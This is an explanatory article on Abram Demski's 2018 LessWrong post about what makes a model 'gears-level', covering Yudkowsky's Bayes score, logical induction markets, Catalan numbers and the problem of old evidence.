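# Abram Demski's "Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation" (2018)

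## Background: Yudkowsky's Bayesian standard and reasoning with limited computation

Abram Demski posted "Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation" on 16 February 2018 on LessWrong, an online forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. The post came out of a conversation with Valentine, another writer there, and a workshop for people from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs courses on reasoning, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that does mathematical work on AI. Valentine had written about "gears-level" models, whose parts constrain one another so tightly that someone who forgot one part could work it out from the rest. Demski wanted to know what makes a model gears-level.

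Demski's title refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2005 essay *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, which asks what separates a technical understanding of something from a merely verbal one. Yudkowsky answered with Bayesian probability theory, the mathematics of how strongly to believe things and how evidence should change those beliefs. That theory describes a reasoner with unlimited time to think. In 2016 a group at MIRI published logical induction, a theory of reasoners with limited time. Demski asks what a good explanation is, using logical induction as the standard instead.

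### Scoring an explanation

Yudkowsky begins with a joke about a physics class. A teacher shows her students a metal plate next to a hot radiator, and they find the near side cool and the far side warm. When she asks why, some write about convection and others about strange patterns of metals in the plate. Nobody writes that it seems impossible. The teacher had turned the plate around before they came in. The students' answers are poor explanations because they would have fit a plate that was warm on the near side equally well. A student who knew the diffusion equation for heat could have used some measurements to estimate how long ago somebody turned the plate.

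To make the difference exact, Yudkowsky treats probability as a fixed lump of clay that a theory spreads over possible outcomes. Adding clay to one outcome means taking it from another, because the total is always 100%. A technical explanation, in this sense, is a theory that concentrates its probability on specific outcomes and so rules others out.

His main example is an experiment whose result is a whole number from 0 to 99, such as the last two digits of a supermarket price. One theory assigns 90% to the number 51. A vaguer theory assigns 90% to the fifties as a whole, or 9% to each of the ten numbers. The result is 51. Supporters of either theory can say that a 90% prediction came true, but the first theory assigned ten times as much probability to the actual result. By Bayes' theorem, even odds between the theories become ten to one in favour of the first, which gives it a probability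 of about 91%. The vaguer theory could not have assigned 90% to every number in the fifties, because those probabilities would add up to 900%.

The vague theory does have the advantage of starting with more credence. There are a hundred theories of the form "exactly this number" and only ten of the form "this group of ten", so if the two kinds seem equally likely at the outset, each exact theory starts with a tenth of the credence of each vague one. A first result of 51 makes the two theories equally likely, and a second 51 makes the exact theory ten times as likely as the vague one.

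To score a series of predictions, Yudkowsky wants a rule with two properties. First, forecasters should do best by stating their honest probabilities. A rule that scores a forecast by the probability it placed on the actual outcome lacks this property. If a light flashes red half the time and green or blue otherwise, the best strategy under that rule is to put all the probability on red. Second, the total score should not depend on how the events are divided up. If someone gives green 60% on the first flash and then blue 25% on the second, their probability for the pair is 15%, and the score for the pair should equal the sum of the two separate scores. The logarithm of the probability has both properties, the second because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The Bayes score of a hypothesis is therefore the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to what happened.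 Logarithms of numbers below one are negative, so a score closer to zero is better.

Suppose two theories predict ten yes-or-no events and are scored in bits, using base-2 logarithms. A theory that gives 90% to its favoured answer each time and is right nine times scores −0.15 nine times and −3.32 once, a total of about −4.7. A theory that always gives 50% to each answer loses one bit per event, so it scores −10 whatever happens. With two misses, the case Yudkowsky works through, the bolder theory would score about −7.9. With three it would score about −11, worse than the 50% theory. The 50% theory is perfectly calibrated, since half of the answers to which it gives 50% turn out true, but it scores badly because it does nothing to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

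The arithmetic works only if nobody adjusts a theory's probabilities after seeing the result, but people constantly do. A numerologist who can't predict next week's lottery ball will still explain why last week's 7 was bound to come up. Yudkowsky also cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who in 1631 described how witch-hunters took a wicked life as proof of guilt and a virtuous life as proof too, because they believed witches feigned virtue. Such reasoners go by a feeling that the story fits, and they can have that feeling about every possible outcome, whereas probabilities must sum to one. Demski uses the usual name for this weakness, hindsight bias: once people know how something turned out, they overrate how well they could have foreseen it. The remedy is to write predictions down in advance, but Yudkowsky calls that rule "a moral custom and not a theorem". The mathematics treats a hypothesis's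 probabilities as fixed, so an ideal Bayesian can score a new theory on old facts, which a logical inductor cannot straightforwardly do.

Yudkowsky also concedes that his standard is "too strict". Darwin's theory in its first decades made no quantitative predictions and mostly explained what naturalists had already seen. Lord Kelvin argued against it with exact calculations that the Sun could not have burned long enough for evolution to occur, but he was wrong because nobody yet knew about nuclear reactions. Yudkowsky suggests the word "semitechnical" for theories like Darwin's, whose predictions are loose but keep coming true. Such theories can still score well over many predictions. A theory that assigns 80% probability to its answers and is right 80% of the time gains only about 0.28 bits per event over a coin flip, but after a hundred events that amounts to odds of more than 200 million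 to one.

### The assumption of unlimited thought

Demski described the Bayesian account as the best "technical understanding" of practical epistemology available when Yudkowsky was writing, but qualified this in a comment under the post. He wrote that Bayesianism isn't a theory of knowledge in the philosophers' sense, since it doesn't explain what knowledge is. He added that it is far from practical in many respects, and that people might do better with techniques developed through practice, such as those of meditation or management science. He stressed "technical" because Bayesian theory makes precise mathematical claims, while in his view competitors such as Karl Popper's philosophy of science do not. He named two competitors that do make such claims. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning studies how many examples a learner needs to find a good rule with high probability, and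 minimum description length prefers the hypothesis that compresses the data most. He considered the Bayesian account better than these two as well, but didn't argue for this.

Even where it applies best, the Bayesian account leaves out computation. Yudkowsky points out that nobody predicts the flight of a 747 particle by particle, because that would take far too much computation, so engineers use a model that needs less. But his score doesn't count this computation. It is defined as if one could simply read off what a hypothesis predicts.

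This standard assumes logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi. Someone who has never computed the digit would sensibly give a 10% probability to its being a 7. But the definition of pi fixes the digit. If it is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, and so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, in the logician's sense that the first can't be true without the second. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning requires a probability of zero, so 10% breaks the laws of probability in either case.

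Several writers have proposed letting reasoners break the rule until they find the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this doesn't answer the original question of which probability to assign in the meantime.

Demski restates the difficulty in terms of the Bayes score. No computer program can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so any fixed set of probabilities that a program can compute will accumulate an infinite loss on such questions. If the loss were finite, the program would favor the correct answer on all but finitely many statements, and adding a list of the exceptions would turn it into a program that decides every statement, which is impossible. Thinking for longer and checking more consequences would obviously improve such probabilities. But this changes beliefs without any new observation, and Bayes' theorem only covers changes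 that come from observations.

Solomonoff induction, the most ambitious version of the Bayesian ideal, has the same problem. Ray Solomonoff devised this method in the 1960s. It weighs every computable hypothesis about a stream of observations, gives those with shorter programs higher prior probability, and updates by Bayes' theorem. Its total prediction error exceeds that of any computable method by at most a constant, but no computer can carry it out.

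### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction starts from an old argument about betting. Someone whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that together are certain to lose money. Avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard for a reasoner with limited computing time, because a bookmaker who has worked out a digit of pi that the reasoner hasn't can win money from them without risk. Garrabrant and colleagues relax the standard by limiting the bookmaker's computing time as well.

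"Logical Induction" describes a market in which every statement in some formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every share and has to buy or sell at that price, so a price of 50 cents amounts to a probability of 50%. A slow theorem prover runs alongside the market, proving or disproving statements over time. In the paper's standard example, by day *n* it has produced every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

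The bookmakers in this market are traders, which are programs that turn the history of prices into orders to buy and sell. Each trader must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Traders play the role of hypotheses in Bayesian theory, but a trader needn't contain any view about what is true. For example, one might just compare the price of a statement with the price of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one.

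*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter paper on the same theory, defines a logical inductor, very roughly, as a market in which no polynomial-time trading strategy with finite risk tolerance earns unbounded profits over time. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 100, the trader has about $50 at risk and can never lose more. Each later purchase is a sure gain of 50 cents, so the profit grows without limit and the market is not a logical inductor.

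Traders can also profit from statements that the prover never proves or disproves. The definition values a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false consistent with the theorems proved so far. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in each of two statements, at 20 and 30 cents a share, and the prover then shows that at least one of them is true without showing which. The shares cost $5 and are now worth at least $10 in every remaining case. A trader exploits the market when these valuations, over all days and all remaining cases, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

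Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market can pass by writing a program that builds one. The result isn't obvious, because the traders react to the prices and the prices have to withstand all the traders at once. Each day the program merges a growing list of traders into a single large one, giving each a budget and giving less weight to those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most a tiny amount. The search succeeds because the rules require a trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. Without that requirement, a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, because it would be worth buying at any price under 50 cents and worth selling at any other. With continuous orders, a trader who switches from buying to selling as the price rises must do neither at some price in between.

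Many results follow from this single criterion. In the limit, the prices form a consistent probability distribution that assigns 1 to every theorem and 0 to every contradiction. The omniscient Bayesian assigns these probabilities from the start.

More surprisingly, a logical inductor can learn to price provable statements correctly before their proofs are found. If a program quickly generates an endless series of provable statements with longer and longer proofs, then from some point on the inductor prices the *n*th statement close to $1 by day *n*, however long the proof takes to find. If the price kept falling short by some fixed margin, a trader starting with $1 could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and keep the profit. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy beginning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the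 earlier ones.

When there is no pattern to find, prices settle on frequencies. For example, if a digit of pi is so remote that no efficient method can predict it, the statement that it is a 7 will trade at about 10 cents until somebody can compute the digit. Ordinary probability theory ruled out this sensible answer.

All of these guarantees concern the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function gives, for every theorem, a day after which its price stays close to $1. They also prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price on day 23 is set to zero, so the criterion constrains prices on any particular day very little. They state that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use" and give the theory the same role as Solomonoff induction, as an ideal with which to compare methods that people can run. Unlike Solomonoff induction,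 logical inductors are at least computable. Demski, who wants advice for human reasoners, calls his summary of the theory a shallow overview and works mostly from the intuitions behind it. The theorems cover markets that run forever, so the conclusions he draws from them about people rest on analogy.

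## What understanding adds to prediction

### Gears in a box

The idea that Demski set out to define comes from Valentine's *Gears in Understanding* (2017), a LessWrong post about a property that a model can have whether or not it is accurate. Valentine compares it to the drawing of a road map. If the lines are thick and smudged, a driver can't tell how far a road runs from a river, however carefully somebody surveyed the land. In a model, the corresponding property is how tightly the parts constrain one another. Valentine judges it with three questions:

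- Does the model make predictions, and if one failed, how much else could you infer from the failure?
- How incoherent is it to imagine that the model is accurate but that one of its variables is different?
- If you knew that the model was accurate but forgot the value of one variable, could you work it out again?

The main example is an opaque box with a gear visible at each end. Someone turns the left-hand gear counterclockwise. The right-hand gear might turn either way, and watching it would reveal little more than whether the number of gears is odd or even. A man called Joe looks inside and says the right-hand gear will turn clockwise. His report is evidence, and it gets stronger as more people look and agree.

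Then Valentine opens the box and shows a row of interlocked gears. Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so tracing the motion along the row shows that the right-hand gear must turn counterclockwise. If this model is right, Joe is wrong, however many people agree with him. If the gear does turn clockwise, only a few things could be wrong with the model. For example, one of the gears might slide up a track instead of rotating. *Gears Level*, an introductory page on the term, explains that someone who forgot which way one gear turned could also work it out from the others.

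The same questions distinguish two pupils who both get a sum right. Adding 25 and 18 involves carrying a 1. A pupil who carries it because the teacher said so can easily imagine the method working without that step, and wouldn't reinvent the step after forgetting it. If this pupil counted 25 tokens and 18 more and got a different answer, they could conclude only that the method doesn't work for tokens. A pupil who knows that the 1 stands for ten would be sure that there was a mistake in the adding or the counting.

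Valentine treats gears as a matter of degree, ranging from scattered facts to systems of axioms, and stresses that having gears differs from being accurate. But he had no exact definition, and when a reader commented under *Gears in Understanding* that they were still confused about what the property was, he replied that he was too.

### The Great Master

Demski uses a thought experiment to reject Yudkowsky's account of technical explanation as the missing definition. The account is an obvious candidate because a model whose parts constrain one another will usually rule out many outcomes. In the thought experiment, someone called the Great Master makes detailed predictions that always come true, and nobody else knows how. A follower whose model is "whatever the Great Master predicts will happen" concentrates probability on specific outcomes and earns a nearly perfect Bayes score, but has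 no idea why any of these things happen.

The outside view, which means reasoning from track records and similar cases, gives the follower an excellent reason to believe the predictions. But the follower lacks an inside view, a model of how the thing works that could be used to derive the predictions.

Demski agrees with the physicist David Deutsch that understanding differs from prediction. In *The Theory of Everything*, the opening chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch imagines that an alien scientist has given us an oracle that can predict the outcome of any possible experiment but explains nothing. He is arguing against instrumentalists, who think that theories are only tools for prediction. He maintains that even for practical purposes, a theory's power to explain matters most and its power to predict is secondary. A commenter on *Gears in Understanding* had already noticed that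 Valentine's three questions resemble Deutsch's criteria for bad explanations, one of which is that people could easily adapt the explanation to account for anything. Demski does not accept all of Deutsch's criticism of Bayesianism, and he regrets that Deutsch gives no technical account of what an explanation is.

Even an ideal Bayesian can learn to trust the Great Master, so this trust is not unique to limited reasoners. Demski therefore rejects the view that gears-level reasoning is simply Bayesian reasoning, where each hypothesis has its own fixed probabilities, and that the outside view comes in only with logical induction, where a trader's bets can shift over time and depend on the rest of the market.

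A Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to every combination of events, including combinations of what the Master predicts and what then happens. One such hypothesis rules out every case in which the two disagree, without giving a mechanism. It may start with a very low prior probability, but rivals that leave out the correlation lose score with each correct prediction. Suppose the odds start at a million to one in favour of the Master guessing at random, and the Master then makes a series of yes-or-no predictions that a guesser would get right half the time. Each success doubles the odds in favour of the hypothesis without a mechanism. After 20 successes the two hypotheses are about equally likely, and after 30 the one without a mechanism leads by about a thousand to one.

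In one sense this Bayesian still has an inside view, since trusting the Master requires a hypothesis that connects the Master with the world. Demski also thinks this trust is reasonable, given the evidence. But the hypothesis isn't a gears-level model. John Wentworth's *Gears vs Behavior* (2019) gives a similar example, Solomonoff induction, which predicts a system's behaviour very well without any view of its insides.

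### Predictions that anyone can work out

Demski first proposes that a model is gears-level when anyone who has it can work out its predictions without extra information, a property called determinism. The model itself can still be probabilistic, because determinism concerns only how predictions are derived from it. For example, five flips of a fair coin can come out in 32 ways, and 10 of these contain exactly three heads, so the probability of three heads is 10/32, or about 31%. Anyone who knows a little combinatorics will get that number from the model, whatever else they believe. The coin model spreads its probability widely, so it does poorly as a technical explanation in Yudkowsky's sense, but it is completely transparent.

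Determinism also protects people from hindsight bias, because anyone can calculate afterwards what such a model would have predicted. The Master's followers can't do this, since only the Master knows what the next prediction will be. The Bayesian's hypothesis without a mechanism is a little better, because it corresponds to probabilities that somebody could write down. But those probabilities are a jumble of the Bayesian's other hypotheses, adjusted to agree with the Master, and an outsider would need to know a great deal about the Bayesian's private beliefs to compute them.

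A commenter found the proposal confusing because Yudkowsky defines a hypothesis by its predictions, which means nobody can have a hypothesis without knowing what it predicts. The commenter suggested that a diagram of causes and effects can be the hypothesis, with the links between its parts as the gears, and that the predictions are the probabilities people calculate from it. Demski agreed that a hypothesis can be a program for generating predictions, but he thought the puzzle remained, since it makes little sense to give someone such a program without also giving them the ability to predict. He answered that people can refer to a hypothesis, and give it some credence, without having it. They might even have its source code, but in a programming language they don't know how to run.

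Demski's example is a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop. (No real program can do this in every case.) Suppose he has one and uses it to make predictions. Other people can believe that the oracle is always right and predict that they would never catch it in a mistake if they could check. But his own hypothesis is the oracle itself, which he can't share without handing over the device. He contrasts this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with rules for how they affect one another's probabilities. Two people with different information will get different predictions from the same network, but both know how to get from the information to the prediction.

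This answer depends on where a model ends and its input begins. Demski admits that he could describe himself either as observing the oracle or as running it as part of his own reasoning. The same choice arises with the Great Master. If the Master's method is part of the model, the followers don't have the model. If the Master's announcements are observations, like a weather forecaster's temperature readings, then "whatever the Master predicts will happen" is a rule that everyone can apply in the same way. Demski treats the announcements as special knowledge, which seems right for any question the Master hasn't yet answered. For followers who have heard the answer, determinism alone doesn't explain what they still lack.

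### Knowing the proof

In Demski's next thought experiment, the Great Master stops making announcements and publishes a fixed set of Doctrines, which followers memorize. Applying the Doctrines always leads to correct predictions, but they are a jumble of rules with no common theme. Demski compares them to a physics textbook taken back to the Middle Ages with its equations turned into tables of numbers. It comes with instructions for using the tables but no account of where the numbers came from. People could use the tables correctly without learning anything about why they work.

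The Doctrines are deterministic, yet the followers seem to understand hardly more than before. Demski points to Valentine's question about forgetting. If someone erased one of the Doctrines, the followers couldn't work it out from the rest and would still be relying on the Master.

Demski's second proposal is that having a gears-level model is like knowing a proof. People may believe a mathematical statement because they read it in a textbook or have a strong intuition that it must be true, but they don't have the gears until they can prove it. The comparison covers determinism too, if a model is like a set of axioms and its predictions are like theorems. It also allows for a model that fixes its predictions completely even though people can't derive them, just as the definition of pi fixes digits that nobody has computed.

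Demski analyzes the Doctrines by noting that mathematicians can often treat the same statement as an axiom or as a theorem. If the Doctrines are axioms, followers who apply them correctly have a gears-level understanding of them. If the Doctrines are theorems that the Master derived from unknown principles, followers can't see the proofs. Demski therefore calls any model "made out of gears" if people can derive its predictions from it (determinism), and "made by gears" if they can derive the model itself from known principles (reconstructability). When a reader proposed calling the two properties "gears" and "meta-gears", Demski objected that people use "gears" to mean both together.

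For a scientific theory, the known principles are a field's hard-won standards for which theories are likely to work. The most basic standard is that a theory should be the simplest one consistent with all the observations. Demski thinks the Doctrines could not possibly meet this standard.

This argument relies heavily on simplicity. Demski concedes that the concept of an axiom is "somewhat slippery", and he treats the Doctrines as theorems because they would make such an inelegant set of axioms. Counting axioms won't measure elegance, because anyone can join a thousand Doctrines with "and" and call the result a single axiom. The philosopher Jamie Tappenden makes a related point about accounts on which theories explain by unifying. He argues that the number of axioms or patterns of argument in a theory isn't a useful measure of how unified it is, and that these accounts also need a distinction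 between natural and artificial categories. Tappenden argues that mathematicians and scientists draw this distinction rationally, but on grounds that vary from case to case. If so, elegance is a real standard that a short formula couldn't capture.

Measuring a theory's length, as Solomonoff induction does with programs, would at least prevent the trick of combining axioms with "and", since the combined axiom is still very long. But the followers still wouldn't know whether a shorter theory exists. If the world were as disorderly as the Doctrines, the Doctrines might be the simplest theory available, and there would be nothing more to understand. Readers of the physics tables example know that a few equations lie behind the numbers, but the medieval users would have to discover this before they could see what they were missing.

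### A trained neural network

Demski offers a large neural network as a more serious example. After training, its outputs follow from its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusted, so it is deterministic. Reconstructability is harder to achieve, because another engineer who knew all the principles behind the network would still produce a very different one unless they used the same training algorithm, data, starting weights, and number and size of layers. Even an engineer who matched every detail and rebuilt the exact network wouldn't see why its conclusions had to follow.

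Demski considers this engineer better off than someone who receives the finished network, but ranks both below someone who understands the structure of the problem and can see why almost any network that performs well on it will have certain structures. Like the engineer, a student can reproduce a proof without being able to explain why it has to be the way it is. So reconstructability must mean more than being able to rebuild a model. The engineer's recipe includes arbitrary details, such as the starting weights, and a person who needs fewer such details to arrive at the model understands it better.

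Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, sets a lower standard for understanding. On this account, a system understands something if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing it models, and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that current deep learning systems often qualify, though they generally fall short of ideal scientific understanding, partly because what they learn is only weakly unified. This standard applies to the network, whereas Demski's applies to the people who have it, so a network could meet Freeborn's standard even if its engineers fell well short of Demski's.

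### The two-level definition

Demski's final definition uses the word "ontology" loosely to mean a paradigm, belief system, model or framework. A conclusion is gears-like relative to an ontology to the extent that someone can "see the derivation" within that ontology. It is gears-like without qualification to the extent that they can also see the derivation of the ontology itself.

These two levels correspond to determinism and reconstructability, and Demski thinks the line between them is partly a matter of convenience. A general-purpose computer that receives the string XYZABC can be described as running the program XYZ on the input ABC or the program XY on the input ZABC, and it does the same thing either way. Similarly, a mathematician can take a statement as an axiom of the whole theory or make it a condition of one theorem.

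People can also see the derivation more or less fully. A mathematician may prove a theorem from the axioms or rely on well-known results that they might struggle to prove on the spot. A reader may follow a proof step by step, as if the steps were almost random, or see it as a simple application of a familiar technique. The axioms can also change. Sometimes an axiom and a theorem merely trade places, but mathematicians can also restate all of number theory in the language of sets, and then they need a translation between the two.

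Demski also wants a derivation to be explicit enough for other people to follow. Everyone can run the program that produces their own thoughts just by thinking, but that program may depend on arbitrary details of their mind that they usually can't consciously access. They then can't explain the train of thought to others and may not be able to repeat it later. Demski concludes that a model is more gears-like the more replicable it is, but he isn't sure whether replicability is an additional requirement or explains where the other requirements come from. His own examples suggest that replicability can't be the whole explanation. Followers can pass on the Doctrines word for word, and an engineer can rebuild a network exactly, without seeing why the model is right.

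Another commenter objected that nobody can see the derivation of their whole ontology, because people must already know something before they can ask how they know it, and their answer will depend on that starting point. Demski replied that he doesn't claim anyone becomes "completely gears at any point". He wrote that people keep looking for more objectivity while continuing to jump ahead of what they can objectively justify. In the post, he had already conceded that nobody can spell out everything that supports a human ontology, because it rests on a mess of evolved neural mechanisms that people can't inspect directly.

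On this reading, "without qualification" is an ideal that people's models can approach but never reach. That is enough for many comparisons. Two people who disagree about a box of gears can jointly trace the motion along the row without first agreeing on what holds metal together or how they came to believe in solid objects. The definition helps less when people start from different ontologies, because each may see a derivation that the other rejects. To decide which ontology gives the better derivation, Demski offers only the preference for simple theories and the standards of particular fields.

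## How a market of hypotheses gives credit, and the problem of old evidence

Demski's definition covers what it takes to understand a model, but not how a reasoner should decide which models to trust. Yudkowsky's Bayes score needs hypotheses with fixed probabilities, but a trader in a logical inductor may change its bets as it computes more.

### Credit for being early

Under Demski's rule, such shifting hypotheses earn credit only by moving the market in the right direction early. His example is the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become less common as numbers get larger. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime.

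Some invented prices show how the rule works. Suppose shares in "this number is prime" sell for 20 cents for every number near a million. A trader that uses the theorem can sell these shares at 20 cents and pay out only about 7 cents each on average. Once prices have dropped to 7 cents, the trader earns nothing more from the theorem. If another trader then points out that even numbers of this size are never prime, the price for odd numbers will rise to about 14 cents. After that, a trader that tries to push the price for odd numbers back down to 7 cents will lose money, even though the theorem is still true.

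Demski uses the rule to explain mathematical work that resembles experimental science. Research in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements, often starts with a sequence of numbers such as the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. According to the online mathematics reference nLab (*Catalan number*), these count, among other things, the ways to bracket a string of letters so that the order of multiplication is clear. There are five ways to bracket four letters: ((ab)c)d, (a(bc))d, (ab)(cd), a((bc)d) and a(b(cd)). Mathematicians calculate some terms by listing the arrangements, look for patterns, and test their guesses on further terms. They often hope to find a closed form, a formula that gives any term directly.

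The value of a closed form is puzzling for a Bayesian because the sequence's definition already assigns 100% probability to every term, and no formula can predict better than that. Bayesians can pretend that they don't know where the numbers came from and are trying to guess them, but Demski objects that this doesn't explain why mathematicians care so much about a closed form.

The closed form for the Catalan numbers is

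C(n) = (2n choose n) / (n + 1),

where "2n choose n" is the number of ways to pick n things out of 2n. For n = 10, this is 184,756 divided by 11, or 16,796, which agrees with the table in Rosetta Code's *Catalan numbers*, a collection of programs for calculating the sequence. Getting the same number by listing would mean writing out 16,796 ways of bracketing eleven letters. Ramani (2026), in *Exact Computation of the Catalan Number C(2,050,572,903)*, took the formula much further. He calculated a term with 1,234,567,890 digits by working out how many times each prime number divides it and multiplying the primes together. Nobody could list that many arrangements.

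In the market, a trader can profit from this speed. Suppose that the statement "C(10) is even" trades at 50 cents while a slow program is still counting. A trader with the formula can buy at 50 cents and collect $1 when the count finishes. A second trader that finds the same formula after the price has reached 99 cents can make only one cent per share. The definition already fixed the answer, but the first trader improved the market's prices before the count finished.

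A trader that bets on a guessed pattern can also lose money. In a lecture reported by the Mathematical Association of America, the mathematician Alissa Crans asked her audience to count certain legal arrangements of disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Her listeners found 14 arrangements of four disks and were soon convinced that the Catalan numbers had appeared again. That pattern predicts 42 arrangements of five disks, but there are 41.

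Demski's account explains why a closed form is valuable, but being able to calculate answers quickly isn't the same as having a gears-level understanding. Someone who guessed the Catalan formula from the first few terms would earn exactly as much from it as someone who could prove it. The guesser could tell from the profits that the formula works, but not why.

### Corrections to Bayesian practice

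Demski draws several lessons from the market for people who think of themselves as Bayesians. He calls them "fast-and-loose corrections".

A market lets a hypothesis leave most questions unanswered, as people's hypotheses do in practice but strictly Bayesian ones can't. A commenter on a later LessWrong post, Richard Ngo's *Towards a Formal Scientific Epistemology* (2026), gave the example of the conservation of energy, which nobody can use on its own to work out the half-life of tritium. Just letting Bayesian hypotheses leave questions unanswered is risky, because a hypothesis could then avoid refutation by predicting almost nothing. In a market, a trader that makes no bets avoids losses but earns nothing.

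Hypotheses also trade at the current price, so their gains and losses depend on when they change position. A trader that buys at 60 cents and later sells at 40 loses 20 cents, but it would lose all 60 if it held on and the statement turned out false. A trader that joins a popular position at 90 cents can gain at most 10. Bayesian updating has no equivalent of these costs, since a Bayesian hypothesis never changes position.

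A hypothesis can also concern the reasoner's own calibration. If statements priced at 95 cents come true only 85% of the time, a trader can sell them and make an average of about 10 cents a share without knowing anything about their subjects. Its sales lower those prices, which makes the reasoner less overconfident. Demski thinks this helps with puzzles like Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account.

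Demski also warns readers not to abandon their Bayesian habits too quickly, because Bayesians handle hindsight bias and evidence they already knew more easily.

### Evidence that everyone already has

In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The planet's closest point to the Sun moves forward by about 43 arcseconds (43/3600 of a degree) a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known about this discrepancy since 1859, but intuitively, explaining it still counted in favour of Einstein's theory.

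Bayes' theorem doesn't seem to allow this. It gives the probability of a hypothesis H after learning the evidence E as

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E).

If E is already certain, P(E) is 1, and so is P(E|H), because supposing H doesn't make E any less certain. Bayes' theorem then reduces to P(H|E) = P(H), so E doesn't change the probability of H. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence and usually raise it as an objection to Bayesianism.

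Demski finds the objection weak, because someone who takes Solomonoff induction as the ideal has a good answer. The ideal reasoner already had general relativity among its hypotheses when the first observations of Mercury came in. People have to find hypotheses one at a time. When they find a new one, they should work out the probability it would have by now if they had considered it from the start. To do this, they multiply its prior probability by the probability it gives to all the evidence so far, even though they knew that evidence before they thought of the hypothesis.

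This procedure guards against theories built to fit the facts. As Ngo points out, each extra bit in a program halves its prior probability. Suppose a program just stores the results of ten past coin flips. It gets them all right, which multiplies its odds relative to the fair-coin hypothesis by 1,024. But storing the results takes ten bits, which divides its prior odds by 1,024, so the two factors cancel.

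A logical inductor can't use this answer. Traders buy and sell at the current price, and a share in a known fact already costs $1, the most it can ever pay. A trader that arrives with a good explanation of Mercury's known orbit therefore can't profit from it. This is why Demski considers the problem in some sense worse for logical induction than for Bayesianism.

A commenter suggested that when people discover something new about a theory, they should undo the mistaken update and calculate again. Demski replied that he would have agreed if he hadn't known about logical induction. He considers logical induction a more rigorous account of how a limited reasoner approximates something it can't compute, and the problem of old evidence arises within that account.

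The difficulty also arises outside markets. The post *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* connects it with a puzzle from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Two agents want to know whether every number has some property that is easy to check. The weaker agent tries a few simple numbers, is surprised each time the property holds, and grows more confident that it always does. The stronger agent could have worked out those cases itself, so they don't surprise it, and its greater knowledge seems to make it learn less from them.

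### Why old evidence deserves suspicion

Demski doesn't want to give full credit for old evidence either. His example in the comments is a friend who says "I saw that coming" every time the stock market moves. When asked how, the friend tells a fairly plausible story about recent news. The friend deserves no credit for this, because they would have had a story for the opposite movement too.

Even an honest search for a theory has this problem if the old facts guided it. Crans's audience chose their pattern because it matched the numbers they had already counted, so the match was little evidence about the next number. Solomonoff induction would correct for this by giving longer theories lower prior probability, but people are bad at measuring a theory's length. Ngo argues that scientists hold their theories in "a big messy neural network", the brain, and that even a theory with precise equations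 needs further assumptions before it predicts anything. Those assumptions can add a lot of complexity that is easy to overlook.

Demski mentions a related danger when people discover new consequences of a theory H they already had. If they find that H implies that a known fact is false, H is refuted. But if H only makes the known fact unlikely, he says a logical inductor won't necessarily lower its belief in H. He considers this an important feature, because if such discoveries always counted against H, anyone could drive belief in H down by choosing the order in which to prove things.

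A calculation shows how this can happen to a reasoner who treats proofs as ordinary evidence. Suppose the reasoner gives H a probability of 1/2 and thinks that, if H is true, some statement B also has a probability of 1/2. Someone then proves that H implies B. This rules out the case in which H is true and B is false, which held half of H's probability, so H drops to 1/3. A proof of a second such consequence lowers it to 1/5. A troublemaker who published only proofs of H's consequences could make the reasoner nearly certain that H is false, even if it is true.

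### Betting on a method

Demski credits a solution to Sam Eisenstat, a researcher at MIRI, and hopes he hasn't garbled it. A trader can't earn money when a new hypothesis fits old facts, but it can bet ahead of time that a particular process for generating hypotheses will eventually produce one that fits them. If it wins, it can bet the winnings on that hypothesis's next predictions. The new hypothesis has no money of its own, but Demski writes that "you may be able to find a benefactor who takes it seriously".

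In an invented example, a market also receives astronomical observations, and everyone knows about Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds. One trader trusts a certain method of searching for short equations. It spends $10 on 50 shares, at 20 cents each, in the statement "by day 100, this method will produce an equation that gives Mercury's extra motion". On day 90 the method produces such an equation, and the shares pay $50. The equation also implies that the Sun bends starlight by a certain amount, which nobody has measured yet. Shares in that prediction cost 25 cents, so the trader can now buy 200. A newcomer with the same equation but only $1 could buy four.

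The larger order pushes the price up further, so Mercury's orbit has helped raise the probability of a new prediction even though its own price never moved. The trader risked $10 on the method finding something, and it is now risking $50 on starlight bending as predicted.

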